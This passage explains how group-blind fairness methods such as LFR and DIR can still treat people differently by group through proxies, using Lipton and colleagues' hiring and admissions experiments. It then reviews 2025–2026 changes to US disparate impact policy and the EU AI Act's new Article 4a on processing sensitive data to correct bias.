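Withholding group membership from a classifier at decision time may satisfy the letter of the law without removing group-based treatment. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, examined methods that use the protected attribute in training but not as an input to the resulting classifier. LFR with shared weights fits this description, although they list LFR and DIR separately as alternative approaches.

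Suppose the other features x reveal the group completely, so that some formula g(x) gives each person's group. Any rule f(x, group) can then be rewritten as

f(x, g(x))

which never uses the group column but makes exactly the same decisions. Lipton and colleagues argue that the rewritten rule should be just as legally suspect as the original. They also warn that group-blind methods give users an incentive to add features that predict the group but not the outcome, since these make parity easier to achieve.

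More often, the features reveal the group only partly. Lipton and colleagues illustrate this with invented hiring data on 2,000 people, in which past employers hired on work experience alone. Women averaged 5 years of experience and men 11, and women tended to have longer hair. They trained a classifier with a method by Zafar and colleagues that limits the link between decisions and sex. The classifier nearly equalized hiring rates, with a ratio of 1.05, by favouring long hair. Several women with more than 12 years of experience lost their place because they had short hair, while some less experienced men with long hair gained one.

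A second experiment used about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Women and men had nearly equal admission rates, so the researchers simulated past discrimination by changing a quarter of the admitted women's labels to "rejected". The other features predicted gender only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.59). Even so, the group-blind method moved 43 applicants from "admit" to "reject", and 5 of them were women whose other features looked typically male.

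*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) points out that the method in this example favours applicants in fields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in fields with more men, such as machine learning. This puts women at a disadvantage for entering male-dominated fields, and over time it may reinforce the imbalance the method is meant to reduce.

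Separate cut-offs for each group are in theory the most accurate option. Lipton and colleagues point out that they also keep people in order within each group, so a better qualified woman never loses out to a less qualified woman. In their test on the Adult dataset, the ratio of women's to men's selection rates was 0.31 for an ordinary classifier, 0.29 with the group-blind method and 0.53 with separate cut-offs at the same accuracy.

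These experiments tested only one group-blind method, and the hair example was built to show the problem, but the same mechanism could affect LFR. If women and men differ in experience, LFR could balance a prototype by grouping experienced people who have short hair with less experienced people who have long hair. DIR needs such proxies less because it uses each person's group directly. That direct use protects women with short hair, but in US hiring it also exposes DIR to the score ban.

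### US federal policy since 2025

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it US policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), all agencies must give its enforcement a lower priority. Several agencies then changed their own rules:

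- In December 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact liability from its regulations under Title VI, which forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. The Department of Transportation (2026) made a matching change in June 2026, and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports a similar decision on schools in July.
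- In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule took effect on 21 July. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed it, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). It is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes.
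- On 29 June 2026, the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer defend themselves by saying that they relied on them in good faith.

The Office of Legal Counsel concluded on 9 June 2026, in an opinion the EEOC had requested, that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone and so push employers towards decisions based on race. In its view, aptitude tests and SAT scores are presumptively job related, and an employer only has to show that a practice is a reasonable way of serving a valid business purpose. The opinion also says that a claim fails if the cost or effectiveness of the proposed alternative is reasonably debatable. Few classifiers trained on LFR's or DIR's output would qualify as alternatives under that standard,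 since most tests found some loss of accuracy.

The opinion does not change Title VII. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says it binds only the EEOC. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that people can still bring their own disparate impact claims. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that former EEOC leaders called the reasoning "legally flawed". The opinion also leaves out the federal law on age discrimination in employment, so its argument does not directly cover age, the usual protected attribute in German Credit. The 1991 score ban doesn't list age either.

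The four-fifths rule may lose the support of the EEOC, its main federal backer. According to a National Law Review article on the agency's agenda, the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and the change taking effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. The plan would not change how other agencies use the guidelines, and even a complete repeal would leave the three-step test in Title VII.

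Potomac Law's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* notes that many states also recognize disparate impact claims under their own laws. For example, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, forbids employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on protected groups, or from using zip codes as a proxy for those groups. The 2025 executive order also directed the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides such state rules, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*.

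US employers face less federal pressure to reduce disparities than when Feldman and colleagues designed DIR, but more federal scrutiny of how they reduce them. Private and state claims still give employers a reason to check their classifiers for disparities. If they find one, replacing a feature that has little to do with the job is easier to defend than adjusting every applicant's data by group.

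### The EU rule on sensitive data

The EU's AI Act deals with whether an organization may process the sensitive data these methods require in the first place. The original Article 10(5) let providers of high-risk AI systems, which include tools for hiring and credit scoring, use such data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced it with Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026. Article 4a extends the permission to organizations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems.

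The permission covers "special categories" of personal data, which under EU data protection law include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age. An employer that wants to reduce a gap between ethnic groups therefore needs it, while one concerned only with women and men does not. Processing must be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough to correct the bias.
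- The organization limits reuse of the data and protects privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorized people have access, and the organization documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it had to use sensitive data.

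LFR with shared weights fits these conditions fairly well. A company can use data on ethnic origin to fit the prototypes, delete that data, and then apply the formula to new applicants without asking their ethnic origin. It would need new data later to check whether the groups' assignments were still balanced. DIR, however, needs every new applicant's ethnic origin for as long as the classifier is in use. A company might argue that each repair is a separate correction, but it would have to explain why a method that uses the data only in training would not be enough.

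The ban on access by other parties also complicates the division of labour that Learning Fair Representations proposes. An employer that holds applicants' ethnic data could not rely on Article 4a to send the data to an outside body for repair. If the employer did the repair itself, it would have to remove the ethnicity column before passing the file to a vendor.

The amendment also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Those duties include examining training data for bias and taking steps to correct it. Article 4a permits the organizations it newly covers to use sensitive data for this purpose but does not require them to look for bias.

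Even if the law allows a company to process data on ethnic origin, the company must also comply with EU equality law, which forbids direct discrimination. This means treating one person less favourably than another on grounds such as ethnic origin or sex. A company that converts the same test score to different values for two applicants because they belong to different groups would have to justify this, perhaps as positive action to compensate for a disadvantage.
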